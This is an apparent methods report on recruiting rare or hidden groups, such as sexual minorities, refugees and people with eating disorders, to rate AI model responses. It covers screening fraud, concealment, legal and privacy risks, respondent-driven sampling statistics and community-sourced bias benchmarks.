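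Professional raters use AI too. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one had been dismissed for it. Reviewers of contractors' work have internal instructions not to use AI detectors, because "they are not reliable", and to judge the overall pattern instead. This evidence is anecdotal and doesn't show how common the practice is. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

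*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) reports that existing text detectors did little better than chance when AI agents imitated whole respondents, which is the case where a developer would most need them. Combining clues from the agents' behavior worked better, although targeted instructions could defeat individual clues. Preference data give a detector even less evidence, since a choice between A and B contains no prose.

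### Members who do not say so

The opposite error occurs when real members leave the box empty. This lowers $s$ in the formula, so the same number of impostors makes up a larger share of the claimants. Suppose the group is 0.5% of users in two countries and 1% of non-members claim falsely in both. If 80% of members disclose in one country, 29% of its claimants are real. If only 20% disclose in the other, where members have more to fear, only 9% are. The measured rates of objection would be 15% and 8%, and a developer might wrongly conclude that the response does less harm in the second country.

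Researchers can estimate how many people conceal a trait without learning who they are. In one method, they show people a list of statements and ask only how many are true of them. A random half of the sample gets the same list with a sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two averages gives the share of people for whom that statement is true. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson used a veiled method like this to ask about sexuality. Compared with direct questions, it raised reports of a non-heterosexual identity by 65% and reports of same-sex experience by 59%. It made little difference on harmless statements, which suggests that the extra reports were not just an artifact of counting. If the veiled estimate is right, about 61% of people with a non-heterosexual identity disclosed it when asked directly.

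A developer can't use this method to recruit people, because it doesn't reveal any individual's answer. But it can show how many members an ordinary screening question misses. It needs a large sample when the trait is rare, since a 0.5% difference between two averages is hard to distinguish from chance.

Whether people disclose that they belong to a group depends partly on what could happen to them if they do. Uganda's Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 provides for life imprisonment for sex between people of the same sex, so a truthful answer there could become evidence. Where disclosure carries no legal risk, people may still worry about an employer or family finding out, or may not trust a technology company with a diagnosis they would readily give a clinic. Others answer honestly but don't recognize themselves in the question, like many of the transgender adults whom Gallup's single question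 missed.

Leaving out members who don't disclose their membership also biases the estimate if they judge responses differently from those who do, just as recruiting only from a support forum does. For instance, if a response that risks exposing members does the most harm to those who still hide their membership, the measured rate of harm will be too low.

### Checks and their costs

The simplest precaution is to hide which trait qualifies people for the study. A screener can ask about a dozen traits without hinting which one matters, and prevent people from trying again with different answers. This works better still if a platform asked about the trait long before the study existed. For one sample in *Lay Conceptions of Sexual Orientation Groups*, a survey dataset from 2012, researchers used existing profiles to offer the study to sexual minorities without telling them that orientation affected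 their eligibility. Of the 121 participants, 58 were gay or lesbian, compared with 12 of 180 in a Mechanical Turk sample for the same project. The drawback is that everyone answers extra questions, some of them intrusive, and group members don't learn at first why they were recruited.

Asking again months later catches careless answers. If 1% of non-members tick the box by accident each time, independently, only one in 10,000 does so twice, and 98% of those who claim membership both times are real members. But people who lie for money tend to remember the lie. If half of the impostors repeat their claim, only half of those who claim membership both times are real members. Asking twice also excludes some real members. If each has a 5% chance of answering wrongly each time, this removes about 10% of them. Some conditions and identities also change between the two dates.

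Documents are harder to fake, but many members don't have them. A person who recovered from anorexia without treatment has no diagnosis to show, and a refugee may have fled without papers. Suppose a document check stops nine in ten impostors but turns away three in ten members. The share of real members among those admitted rises from 33% to 78%, and the measured rate of objection rises from 17% to 32%. This is a large improvement if the excluded members judge like the admitted ones, but they may not, because people with a formal diagnosis have often had more serious illness or better access to care.

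A community organization can vouch for people it already knows, as peers do for one another in respondent-driven sampling. It could give each member a single-use code, so the developer learns that a rater belongs to the group without learning the rater's name. The organization then decides who counts as a member, and people who have never contacted it can't take part. Its staff also need to be paid for this work, and members can still sell their codes.

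Checks against fraud can exclude a rare group. Existing strategies for stopping impostors may shut out autistic participants, according to a methodology paper on focus groups with autistic people (abstract reproduced by Behaviorist Book Club). Tests based on typing can also exclude people who dictate their answers, because dictation may produce very few keystrokes, one of the signs that Zhang and colleagues used to flag AI. Their false-positive rate of 2.4% comes from a general sample, and the rate could be much higher among people with a motor disability. Developers should test a check on known members of the group before using it to reject anyone.

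### Correcting the estimate for false members

Statistical correction leaves the impostors in the sample and removes their average effect. If $q$ is the share of claimants who are real and $h_0$ is the rate of objection among non-members, the group's rate is

$$h = \frac{\text{measured rate} - (1-q)\,h_0}{q}.$$

With a measured rate of 16.7%, $q = 0.334$ and $h_0 = 0.05$, this recovers the true rate of 40%. But dividing by $q$ triples the margin of error. With 96 claimants, the margin would be about 22 points, and reducing it to 10 points would take about 480 claimants.

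Those margins assume that the developer knows $q$ exactly. If 1% of non-members falsely claim membership, a developer who believes the figure is 0.5% gets a corrected rate of 28%, and one who believes it is 1.5% gets 52%. An error of half a percentage point in $q$ therefore distorts the corrected rate more than a sampling error of 10 points. The formula also assumes that impostors judge like other non-members, but people who click at random do not.

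A developer could estimate $q$ by thoroughly verifying a random subset of claimants, for example with interviews. The developer could then also estimate $h_0$ from the impostors' answers instead of assuming it. If the developer can afford only one measure, verifying a smaller sample is usually better than correcting a large one in which two-thirds of the members are impostors.

### Legal limits and the danger of a list

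Most of these checks require a record of who belongs to the group. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, unless an exception applies. The same rule covers genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. Information that reveals such a trait indirectly can also count. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal the official's sexual orientation. A list of people invited to a study through a patients' forum could therefore be health data even if it records no diagnoses.

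Explicit consent is the GDPR exception a developer would most naturally use. It must be specific, informed and freely given, and people can withdraw it at any time. Because consent must be informed, a developer using the hidden-criterion approach may be able to keep quiet about which trait decides eligibility, but must tell people that it is collecting sensitive data and why. Consent is also less clearly free when someone's main income depends on giving it. Another exception covers scientific research and statistics, but it needs a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned. A company tuning a commercial product can't assume that it qualifies.

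The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An ordinary chatbot would not usually count as high-risk. National law can add limits. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not rest on ethnic or racial origin. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. Its federal medical privacy law applies mainly to health providers and insurers and does not cover what a rater tells a rating platform.

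The GDPR also requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete or anonymize it once they no longer need it. For a single estimate, the developer can calculate the group's rate and then destroy the link between names and membership. For repeated checks or monthly tests with the same panel, the developer needs to keep that link until they end. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the data is still personal for anyone who holds the key.

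Material from rating projects does leak. 404 Media saw real users' prompts and internal documents for its report on OpenAI's contractors. A leak that would only embarrass most raters could give a persecuted group's enemies a list of targets. Dutch population registers recorded religion for ordinary administrative reasons before the Second World War, and the German occupiers later used them to find Jews. Deleting names doesn't always remove the danger, because a table showing only one rater of a certain religion in a small town may be enough to identify that person.

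Members bear the risk of being exposed, while the developer gets most of the benefit of an accurate estimate. If exposure could lead to prison or violence, it may be better to leave the names with a trusted organization and accept weaker verification. In some countries, even that organization can't safely keep a list.

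## Respondent-driven sampling: recruiting through the group's own social ties

Members of a group may know one another even when a list of them is too dangerous to keep or never existed. In respondent-driven sampling (RDS), participants invite people they know from the same group, and researchers weight each participant's answers according to how many members that participant knows. Heckathorn proposed the method in 1997 and used it with people who inject drugs in Connecticut. It is now common in HIV research. *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects* (Rohe, 2017) cites a count of more than 460 RDS studies in 69 countries.

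### Seeds, coupons and waves

A study begins with a handful of group members, called seeds, whom the researchers find however they can. Each seed answers the survey and receives numbered coupons, usually three, to pass on to other members. Any member who brings a valid coupon can take part and gets coupons too. The researchers use the coupon numbers to track who recruited whom, so they don't need names. Participants earn one payment for taking part and another for each person they recruit. For example, *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda* (Hladik, Barker and colleagues, 2012) reports payments of $3 per visit and $1 per eligible recruit.

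The seeds form wave zero, their recruits form wave one, and so on. If every participant recruited two others, a single seed would lead to 127 participants by wave six, counting the seed. Real chains are much less regular. *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics in respondent driven sampling* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021) covers 53 RDS samples with 36,547 participants in 12 countries. In these samples, 47% of participants and about a third of the seeds recruited nobody.

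The method avoids most of the screening that makes oversampling expensive. In Kampala, people redeemed 455 coupons, and 286 of those people qualified for the survey. Finding 286 members of a group that makes up 0.5% of users would take about 57,000 contacts if users were screened at random. RDS also gives members some control over who learns about them because, as Leonard points out, researchers don't know who a potential participant is until that person decides to act on a referral.

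The limit on coupons stops one popular person from filling the sample with friends. It also makes the chains longer, so the later waves depend less on who the seeds were. Suppose a group consists of two equally large circles of friends, 80% of each member's ties are within their own circle, and all the seeds come from circle A. Wave one will then be 80% from circle A, wave two 68%, wave three 61%, and wave six 52%. If 95% of ties are within a circle, wave six will still be 77% from circle A.

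Heckathorn's theory predicts that the makeup of a sample settles quickly regardless of which seeds start the recruitment, usually to within two percentage points in fewer than six waves. Inghels, Kouassi and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Telephone peer recruitment and interviewing during a respondent-driven sampling (RDS) survey*, using eight characteristics of men who have sex with men in Côte d'Ivoire. Seven settled by wave six, but the share living in Abidjan, the largest city, didn't level off until around wave 16.

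### Weighting by the number of ties

Even after its makeup has settled, the sample overrepresents people who know many group members, because they have more chances to receive a coupon. A participant's degree is the number of other group members they know. If everyone passes coupons to randomly chosen contacts, a member's chance of entering the sample is proportional to their degree, so researchers weight each answer by one divided by the participant's degree.

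Salganik and Heckathorn (2004), in *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling*, developed a correction that makes estimates asymptotically unbiased under certain conditions, which means that any systematic error disappears as the sample grows. A later and simpler version is now in wide use. If participant $i$ has degree $d_i$ and answer $y_i$ (1 for "harmful", 0 for "not harmful"), the estimated share of the group that finds a response harmful is

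$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{\sum_i y_i / d_i}{\sum_i 1 / d_i}.$$

Suppose a sample has 100 participants. Fifty find the response harmful and know 5 other members each, while the other fifty do not find it harmful and know 20 each. The first fifty contribute $50/5 = 10$ and the others $50/20 = 2.5$, so the estimate is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 2.5} = 80\%,$$

although only half of the sample objected. The correction makes sense if one counts ties. In a group of 100 with 80 objectors, the objectors would have $80 \times 5 = 400$ ties and the other 20 members would also have $20 \times 20 = 400$. Coupons that travel along ties would therefore reach the two kinds of member equally often.

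Weighting makes little difference when degree is unrelated to the answer. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, simulated RDS on real social networks and found that weighted and unweighted estimates were usually about equally accurate. For three traits more strongly related to degree, such as unemployment, weighting reduced the typical error by 6 to 13 percentage points. Weights could easily matter for ratings of harm too, for example if a response is worst for members who have little support from others.

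### The assumptions and how they fail

The weights work only if the group forms a connected network, ties are mutual, and participants choose recruits at random from their contacts in the group and accurately report how many such contacts they have. In standard theory, the same person can also enter the sample repeatedly, which isn't allowed in real studies. This simplification is harmless as long as the sample is a small part of the group.

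It is hard to check whether a group's members are all connected without a map of their network. In *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012) studied a rural Ugandan population that researchers had already surveyed in full, so they could confirm that at least 73% of the men belonged to a single network. These men lived in neighboring villages and had no reason to hide. Members of a hidden population may be much less connected, and a coupon can't reach a member whom no other member knows.

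The same study casts doubt on the assumption that ties are mutual. McCreesh and colleagues asked participants to name their contacts before handing out coupons, but only 30% of recruits were people their recruiter had named. Either many ties ran in only one direction or people gave incomplete lists, and both are a problem for the weights.

Participants don't choose recruits at random either. Goel and Salganik describe a study in Brazil in which men preferred to recruit acquaintances who they thought took more sexual risks, because those men would benefit most from an HIV test. That was considerate, but it biased the sample. A rater might likewise pass a coupon to the friend who complains most about chatbots. If members who object are twice as likely to be chosen as other members with the same degree, a true rate of 40% becomes

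$$\frac{2 \times 0.40}{2 \times 0.40 + 0.60} = 57\%,$$

and weighting by degree does nothing to correct it.

Accurate degrees are hard to obtain because few people count their ties. In the samples Avery and colleagues collected, 82% of the reported degrees above 15 were multiples of ten. The distributions were also extremely skewed. Among men who have sex with men in Montreal, the median was 30 and the mean was 169. Across all 53 samples, 14 contained someone who reported more than 1,000 ties. Avery and colleagues consider such reports imprecise rather than wrong, since a person active in a community for years could know that many members.

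Errors in the reported number of ties matter most when the number is small. Rounding 19 up to 20 hardly changes a weight, but reporting one tie instead of two doubles it. The wording of the question also matters, since some studies ask how many members a person knows, while others count only those the person has seen in the past week or month. If everyone overstates their degree by the same factor, the estimate doesn't change, because it depends only on the ratios between weights. But if the objectors in the example above had reported 10 ties instead of 5, the estimate would have been 67% instead of 80%.

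### How precise the estimates are

Goel and Salganik used simulations to measure how well RDS works when all its assumptions hold. They used 85 networks in which they knew every person's ties and traits. One consisted of 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of them sex workers, people who injected drugs, and their partners. The others were friendship networks from 84 groups of school students. On each network they simulated 10,000 RDS surveys of 500 people each and compared the estimates with the true values.

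The estimates were right on average, with a typical bias of less than 0.05 percentage points, but individual surveys were often far off. The median design effect was 5.9 in the schools and 11.0 in Colorado Springs, where it ranged from 5.7 to 58.3 depending on the trait. Goel and Salganik summarize the variance as typically 5 to 10 times that of simple random sampling. Researchers in more than half of the 91 RDS studies in one review had planned for a design effect below 1.5.

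RDS estimates are less precise because a participant's recruits, and their recruits in turn, tend to share that participant's traits. The usual error margins understate this loss of precision. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of surveys, but in the simulations the standard RDS intervals contained it only about half the time in Colorado Springs and 62% of the time in the schools.

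In *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling*, Verdery, Mouw and colleagues (2015) explain part of this failure with two small invented networks. The networks have the same number of people and ties, and in both, two-thirds of ties connect people who are alike on the trait of interest. These ties are spread evenly in network A, but in network B similar people form tight clusters with few routes out, so a recruitment chain can stay in one cluster for a long time. For a sample of 5,000, they calculated exact design effects of 2.0 for network A and 29.3 for network B.

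A standard method for estimating the variance gives the same result for both networks because it uses only how often people with the trait recruit others with it, and that frequency is identical in the two. A researcher working in network B would therefore report a margin of error nearly four times too narrow. Verdery and colleagues then tested 215 real school and Facebook networks, and every one violated the assumption behind the standard methods. Most samples simulated from those networks nevertheless passed a test of that assumption, so a researcher with a single sample would usually not detect the violation.

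Such clusters can form around a characteristic that nobody recorded. For example, some members of a religious minority might have friends throughout the group, while others know only people from their own congregation. If what members find offensive also differs by congregation, a survey that doesn't record congregation will understate the uncertainty in its estimates.

Rohe found a threshold beyond which recruiting more people helps surprisingly little. Let $m$ be the average number of recruits per participant and $\lambda_2$ a measure of how sharply the network divides, technically the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix of recruitment probabilities. For two equal circles of friends, $\lambda_2$ is roughly the share of ties within a circle minus the share between circles. The design effect keeps growing as the sample grows if

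$$m > \frac{1}{\lambda_2^2}.$$

With two recruits per participant, the threshold is $\lambda_2 \approx 0.71$, which corresponds to about 85% of ties staying within a circle. If 95% of ties stay within, $\lambda_2$ is 0.9, and doubling a large sample shrinks the margin of error by only about 10%, compared with 29% under simple random sampling. Halving the margin would take nearly 100 times as many people instead of four times as many, and a rare group might not have that many members.

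In a fast-growing recruitment chain, most participants are in the last few waves, where they are only a few steps apart. Giving each participant fewer recruitment coupons slows the chain's growth, and Avery and colleagues found the longest chains in studies that gave each person only two. But because nearly half of participants recruit nobody, recruitment would soon stop in a study that gave each person only one.

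Newer methods try to produce more accurate margins of error. Rohe proposed resampling the data along the branching tree of recruitment, which the older method treats as a single line. In Rohe's simulations, the older method's 90% intervals sometimes contained the true value only 10% of the time, while the new intervals tended to be too wide. Green, McCormick and Raftery (2020) proved in *Consistency for the tree bootstrap in respondent-driven sampling* that a related method works in large samples if everyone recruits the same number of people. These methods describe the uncertainty better but don't reduce it.

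Field studies give lower estimates of the design effect. *An empirical examination of respondent driven sampling design effects* (2013) reports an average of 2.33, but suggests that 3 or 4 might be more appropriate for planning. Hladik and colleagues calculated 2.3 for HIV infection in Kampala. However, field researchers usually have to estimate the design effect from the sample itself, and the standard methods can miss the clustering that makes it large. The simulations are probably the better guide, even though school friendships may differ from the ties within a hidden population.

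The table shows how many members a developer in the running case would need to estimate the group's objection rate to within 10 percentage points.

| Basis for the design effect | Design effect | Members needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 1 | 96 |
| Average estimate from field studies | 2.33 | 224 |
| Upper planning figure from the same paper | 4 | 384 |
| Goel and Salganik, typical range | 5 to 10 | 480 to 960 |
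| Goel and Salganik, median in Colorado Springs | 11.0 | 1,056 |
| Verdery and colleagues, network B | 29.3 | About 2,800 |

A developer who stopped at 96 members would have a margin of error of 22 to 32 percentage points under Goel and Salganik's typical range of design effects. An observed rate of 40% could then mean anything from a minor problem to one that affects most of the group.

Ordinary screening is cheaper than RDS for estimating a harm if members answer a screening question honestly and few non-members claim to belong. At 10 cents per online screening answer and a dollar per comparison, screening 19,200 people to find 96 members and paying each member for 50 comparisons would cost about $6,700. Paying 480 to 960 RDS participants for 50 comparisons each would cost $24,000 to $48,000, plus the recruitment payments. RDS makes sense mainly when members will not identify themselves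 to a stranger, or when there is no large pool to screen.

### Tests against known populations

A simulation can't show how real people hand out coupons, so McCreesh and colleagues ran an RDS survey among the 2,402 male heads of household in 25 Ugandan villages. An annual census supplied the true figures for these men. Ten seeds led to 927 participants in 54 days. The men received soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar for each interview and each successful recruitment.

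The sample resembled the population in many ways, but it included too few young and well-off men. The table shows some of the larger errors. "Weighted" refers to weighting by one over degree.

| Group | True share | Share of RDS sample | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–29 | 20.2% | 13.3% | 12.9% |
| Aged 50 or over | 29.7% | 37.3% | 39.5% |
| Highest socioeconomic group | 25.7% | 17.9% | 17.0% |
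| Lowest socioeconomic group | 21.4% | 26.6% | 29.0% |

In all four rows, weighting made the estimate worse. Across all the characteristics, it brought only 31% to 37% of estimates closer to the truth, depending on the version of the method and the sample size. The 95% intervals contained the true value 50% to 74% of the time.

Follow-up interviews suggested that this happened because some older men did not regard young unmarried men as heads of household and so didn't invite them, and because a bar of soap appealed more to poor men than to rich ones. Neither reason has anything to do with how many people a man knows. When McCreesh and colleagues instead used weights based on the census, which captured who had been likely to join, 87% of the full sample's estimates improved. A developer studying a hidden population has no census from which to calculate such weights.

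The first of these problems could easily arise with raters. A developer may define a group as everyone who has ever had an eating disorder, while participants invite only friends who are visibly ill or in treatment. Recruitment would then follow the participants' narrower definition, and the developer couldn't detect the mismatch from the data.

The test is limited evidence because it was a single survey of men who had nothing to hide, and it recruited 39% of the population, far more than most RDS studies would. McCreesh and colleagues think the biases might be larger in a stigmatized group. They conclude that researchers should treat RDS as a "(potentially superior) form of convenience sampling", meaning a sample of whoever is easiest to reach.

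In *Population-based assessment of health, healthcare utilisation, and specific needs of Syrian migrants*, Weinmann, AlZahmi and colleagues (2019) compared RDS directly with random sampling in Munich. They wrote to 374 Syrian-born adults drawn at random from the city's population register, and 49 completed an online questionnaire. The RDS sample started with 16 seeds, and participants passed access codes on to people they knew, which produced 195 completed questionnaires.

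According to the register, 20.5% of the random sample were German citizens. The weighted RDS estimate was 0.5%, with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 1.5%. The unweighted estimate was 1.9%, so weighting again moved the estimate further from the register figure. Any migrants without legal status who are missing from the register are unlikely to explain the gap, because unregistered people would have to outnumber registered ones by about 40 to 1. The recruitment chains probably ran among recent arrivals and seldom reached people who had settled in Germany long ago. The sample had reached equilibrium after a single wave by one of Heckathorn's criteria, so this check did not detect the problem.

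The random sample also had a weakness, because only 13% of those invited took part. Its estimate of the share of citizens, 28.6%, was somewhat too high, though the true figure was within the margin of error. RDS recruited four times as many people, and they were younger and less likely to hold a university degree. The RDS sample might well be more useful to a developer who wants to detect harms that recent refugees would notice, but it could be badly misleading for estimating how common a harm is among all Syrians in Munich.

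### Recruitment under threat, by telephone and online

Hladik and colleagues' survey in Kampala shows how RDS can falter in a country that criminalizes the group being surveyed. To protect participants, the researchers kept the survey anonymous. A scanner converted fingerprints into codes without storing the images, so staff could recognize people who tried to enroll twice. The same office also surveyed four other groups, so a visit did not reveal which group a person belonged to.

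Recruitment slowed anyway after the authorities arrested three activists in June 2008. It recovered in August, then dropped again after further arrests in September. The researchers added six seeds and raised the number of coupons per person from two to as many as six, but turnout remained low. They stopped in March 2009, close to the planned end, with 300 participants instead of 600. The men who stayed away may have been those with the most to lose, in which case weighting by degree cannot correct for their absence.

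Telephone surveys remove the need to visit an office. In Côte d'Ivoire, Inghels and colleagues sent seeds a text message with the number of a free hotline. The message did not mention sex between men, in case someone else read it. Interviewers asked about sexual history only partway through the call, which made it harder to guess who qualified. Of the 534 people interviewed, 16 did not belong to the group. Participants received $2.50 by mobile transfer for each recruit who finished the interview.

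The survey reached 518 men in nine months, and 23.5% of them lived in a different region from their recruiter. Only 19% knew of a local organization for men who have sex with men, compared with 41% in an earlier survey that used paper coupons in five cities. The two surveys covered different places and years, but the gap suggests that telephone recruitment reached men who were less connected to community organizations. It still missed many older and less educated men. Two of the eight seeds, both in Abidjan, accounted for about 80% of the sample.

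Some answers about degree, the number of other group members a participant knows, were plainly wrong. Five men said they knew no other members, although a member had invited them. Capping answers at 100 changed the estimates very little.

Online recruitment is faster still and suits a developer whose users are already online. An early test among students at a large American university let researchers compare the results with known figures. Goel and Salganik report that the estimates were generally within five percentage points of the truth, but that most of the traits had true shares below 10%, so a five-point error could be more than half of the true value.

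More recent work hasn't settled whether online samples meet the conditions for valid estimates. *Viability of Web-Based Respondent-Driven Sampling of Belgian Men Who Have Sex With Men* (2025) calls the method promising but says that many studies don't report enough information to tell. The double payment also gives cheats an extra reason to invent people, since someone who poses as their own recruit collects both rewards. Inghels and colleagues compared telephone numbers to detect this. But telephone numbers linked to referral codes partly reveal who knows whom in the group, and a leak could endanger people who never took part.

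### What changes when participants rate model responses

The studies above measured infections, demographic facts and behavior. Rating a model's responses differs from this in ways that mostly make RDS harder to use.

A health survey needs one blood sample from each participant, whereas a developer would want dozens of judgments. All of a person's judgments carry the same weight, so an error in that person's degree affects every item they rate. Suppose 199 participants report 20 ties each and one reports a single tie. That person supplies 9% of the total weight in the estimate for every response the whole sample judges.

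The design effect would also vary from one response to the next. In the Colorado Springs network, it was ten times as large for some traits as for others, although the people and ties were the same. Friends may agree more closely about a religious joke than about medical advice. The same raters could therefore give a developer a usable estimate for one response and a nearly worthless one for another, with similar-looking margins of error.

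Friends can also influence one another's judgments. Unlike HIV status, whether someone finds a response offensive can change after a conversation with a recruiter. If participants discuss the task when they hand over a coupon, their recruits arrive with partly formed opinions. Developers could ask participants not to describe the responses, and could give recruits different items to rate than their recruiters had, but neither measure would remove the views that friends already share.

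Chains of like-minded friends can even prevent a harm from being detected, though detection otherwise takes few people. Suppose the group in the running case consists of two equal circles of friends, and 75% of one and 5% of the other find the response harmful. The overall rate is still 40%, and six randomly chosen members have a 95% chance of including someone who objects. But if all six come from one chain that never leaves its circle, and the chain is equally likely to start in either circle, the chance is only about 63%. Choosing three members from each circle would raise it to nearly 99%. For detection, a developer should therefore start short chains from seeds who differ as much as possible, and doesn't need to weight the responses.

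RDS works best for groups whose members know and socialize with one another, such as refugees from one country or speakers of a minority language. Many concentrated harms affect people who share a condition or experience but have never met. Someone recovering from anorexia may not know anyone else who has had it, or may know several such people without realizing it. That person has a degree of zero and no chance of receiving a coupon.

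Weighting can't represent people who have no chance of entering the sample. Suppose a quarter of the group knows no other member, and 70% of these isolated members find the response harmful, compared with 30% of the rest. The true rate is

$$0.25 \times 0.70 + 0.75 \times 0.30 = 40\%,$$

but an RDS survey that met every other assumption would settle on 30%, however many people it recruited. A developer could look for this problem in advance by screening a general pool for a few dozen members and asking how many others they know. If many of them answer "none", referrals will miss much of the group.

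## Community recruitment, harm reports and expert stand-ins

Someone who knows no other member of a group may still read its forum, subscribe to a charity's newsletter or complain when a chatbot does harm. Researchers can reach such people by posting a call for participants where members gather, or by letting anyone report a harm. If members are too few or too ill to ask, a developer can have professionals judge on their behalf. With most of these approaches, nobody knows how likely a given member was to take part, which matters much more for estimating how common a harm is than for detecting it.

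### Recruiting through organizations and online communities

The simplest approach is to send a call through mailing lists, clubs and online groups, and to ask participants to pass it on, which is known as snowball recruitment. Snowball recruitment resembles respondent-driven sampling (RDS), but the responses can't be weighted in the same way because nobody records how many group members each participant knows.

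*WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) used a call of this kind to build a test for anti-LGBTQ+ bias in language models. The team recruited 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults through university mailing lists, community channels on Slack and Discord, and Twitter. Respondents described stereotypes that had harmed them. The team condensed the answers into 182 phrases and combined these with names and identity terms to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair make the same hostile statement, one about an LGBTQ+ person and the other about someone who is straight or not transgender. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it gives the sentence about the LGBTQ+ person the higher probability, so an unbiased model scores 50. The 20 models tested, all much smaller than today's chatbots, averaged 66.5.

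In preference data, a community member can object to a harm only if it appears among the candidate responses. Felkner and colleagues' survey avoids this weakness because respondents could name harms that no model had yet shown them. Separate scores for subgroups also showed that the models were most biased against asexual people, with an average score of 75.9, although only about 30 respondents were asexual.

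Felkner and colleagues then trained 16 of the models further on text about LGBTQ+ topics. Training on news articles lowered the average bias score from 66.5 to 57.2, and training on tweets lowered it to 49.5. The team attributes the tweets' larger effect to direct input from the community, but it selected the tweets by hashtag and did not establish who wrote them. The training also helped some small subgroups less. News articles increased the average bias against asexual people, perhaps because text about a whole community mostly concerns its larger subgroups.

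Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind chose long discussions with fewer people. For *STELA*, they held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans, recruited by a vendor from four communities (women, and Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people). Experts on abusive speech first listed themes for each community. The team then generated conversations on these themes with a language model and picked six to ten borderline ones per session. Participants rated the chatbot's replies, discussed them and rated them again. In each community's first session, the moderator also asked what the experts' themes had missed, and the team added the answers before the second session.

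In one conversation, a person from rural Southeast Asia asks a chatbot about scholarships. When the person mentions having worked as a software engineer for five years, the chatbot replies that they no longer count as underprivileged. Participants objected that the chatbot had jumped to a conclusion and might discourage someone from studying. The reply contains no insult, so a rater looking for toxic language would probably not flag it.

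Bergman and colleagues turned the participants' comments into 38 rules and compared them with the published rules for three models, Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. Ten of the participants' rules called for impartiality, compared with one in the three developers' sets combined. Participants never raised the long-term risks of AI, which the Claude rules covered. The researchers had chosen the conversations for possible prejudice, which probably explains part of the difference. The study did not test how the participants' rules would change a model.

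The number of participants limits how rare a harm such a project can find. If 1% of a community has experienced some harm, a random sample of 295 members has a 95% chance of including at least one of those people. The focus groups included 11 African Americans, and a sample of that size has about a 10% chance. Eleven would be plenty for the running case's response, because 40% of members object to it.

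Real participants aren't a random sample of their community, however. In Felkner and colleagues' survey, older people, Black, Hispanic and Native American people, and people outside the United States were underrepresented, so a stereotype that mainly hurts elderly lesbians could easily be missing from the benchmark. Recruiting through several unrelated organizations would help more than recruiting more people through the same one.

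### Sampling places and times

Time-location sampling also recruits members where they gather, but it lets researchers estimate each participant's chance of selection. They list the venues that members visit and the days and hours when they do so, draw some of these time slots at random, and invite members who are present. Suppose they draw $m$ of $M$ slots and invite a fraction $f$ of the members at each. Someone who attends $a_i$ of the $M$ slots can then expect

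$$E_i = \frac{m}{M} \times f \times a_i$$

invitations. Participants report how often they visit, and the researchers weight each answer by $1/a_i$.

Suppose half of the group visits a support center every week and the other half visits once every four weeks. If 20% of the frequent visitors and 60% of the occasional ones find a response harmful, the true rate is 40%. A sample recruited at the center will contain four frequent visitors for every occasional one, so the unweighted rate will be 28%. Weighting each rater by the inverse of their visit frequency brings the estimate back to 40%.

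The correction depends on people remembering how often they visit, and it can't represent members who never go to any listed venue. A developer could adapt the method to online forums by picking hours at random and inviting whoever posts then. People who only read could not be selected, and they may be the members most anxious about exposure.

### A community sample compared with probability samples

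The 2015 US Transgender Survey shows how far a very large community sample can differ from a probability sample. More than 800 organizations and 150 online communities announced the survey, and 27,715 people responded (Liu and Wilkinson, 2021, *Marital status differences in suicidality among transgender people*). *One Size Does Not Fit All* (D'Angelo, Syrulnik and colleagues, 2020) compared these respondents with 3,075 transgender participants in the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a US government health survey that uses probability sampling. Both columns below are weighted.

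| Characteristic | US Transgender Survey | Government health survey |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 42% | 22% |
| Aged 65 or over | 2% | 17% |
| Graduated from college or technical school | 47% | 14% |
| Owns a home | 16% | 55% |
| Household income below $25,000 | 38% | 39% |

D'Angelo and colleagues had a reason to emphasize the sample's flaws, because they wanted to discredit a study that had used the Transgender Survey to argue against attempts to change people's gender identity. Some of the gaps also overlap. For example, 40% of the survey's respondents neither owned nor rented a home, as one would expect of young adults who live with their parents. The two samples have almost the same share of people with low incomes, so a developer who had checked only income would have concluded that the community sample was representative.

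Henderson, Blosnich and colleagues (2019) compare the two kinds of sample more even-handedly in *Considerations on Sampling in Transgender Health Disparities Research*, although one of them also co-wrote the Transgender Survey's report. They suggest that the true health disparities lie somewhere between the two kinds of sample's estimates. Probability surveys that draw on home addresses miss people who are homeless or in prison, and some people won't disclose their identity to a government interviewer. The health survey also asked people directly whether they were transgender, but asking separately about sex at birth and current gender identifies about twice as many people.

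Results from TransPop, which used those two questions with a probability sample, support this caution about age. Reisner and colleagues report that 69% of its transgender participants were under 40. In the government survey, 52% were under 45, compared with 84% in the Transgender Survey. The Transgender Survey may therefore skew less toward young people than D'Angelo and colleagues' comparison implies.

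The evidence that community samples overrepresent educated people is more consistent. *Exploring the Experiences of Transgender and Gender Diverse Adults*, which uses Transgender Survey data, acknowledges that the sample is younger, whiter and more educated than the population is thought to be. In another survey of transgender Americans, *'I Would Feel Failed By the Medical Community Entirely'*, 77% of participants had a college degree, compared with 15% of the population.

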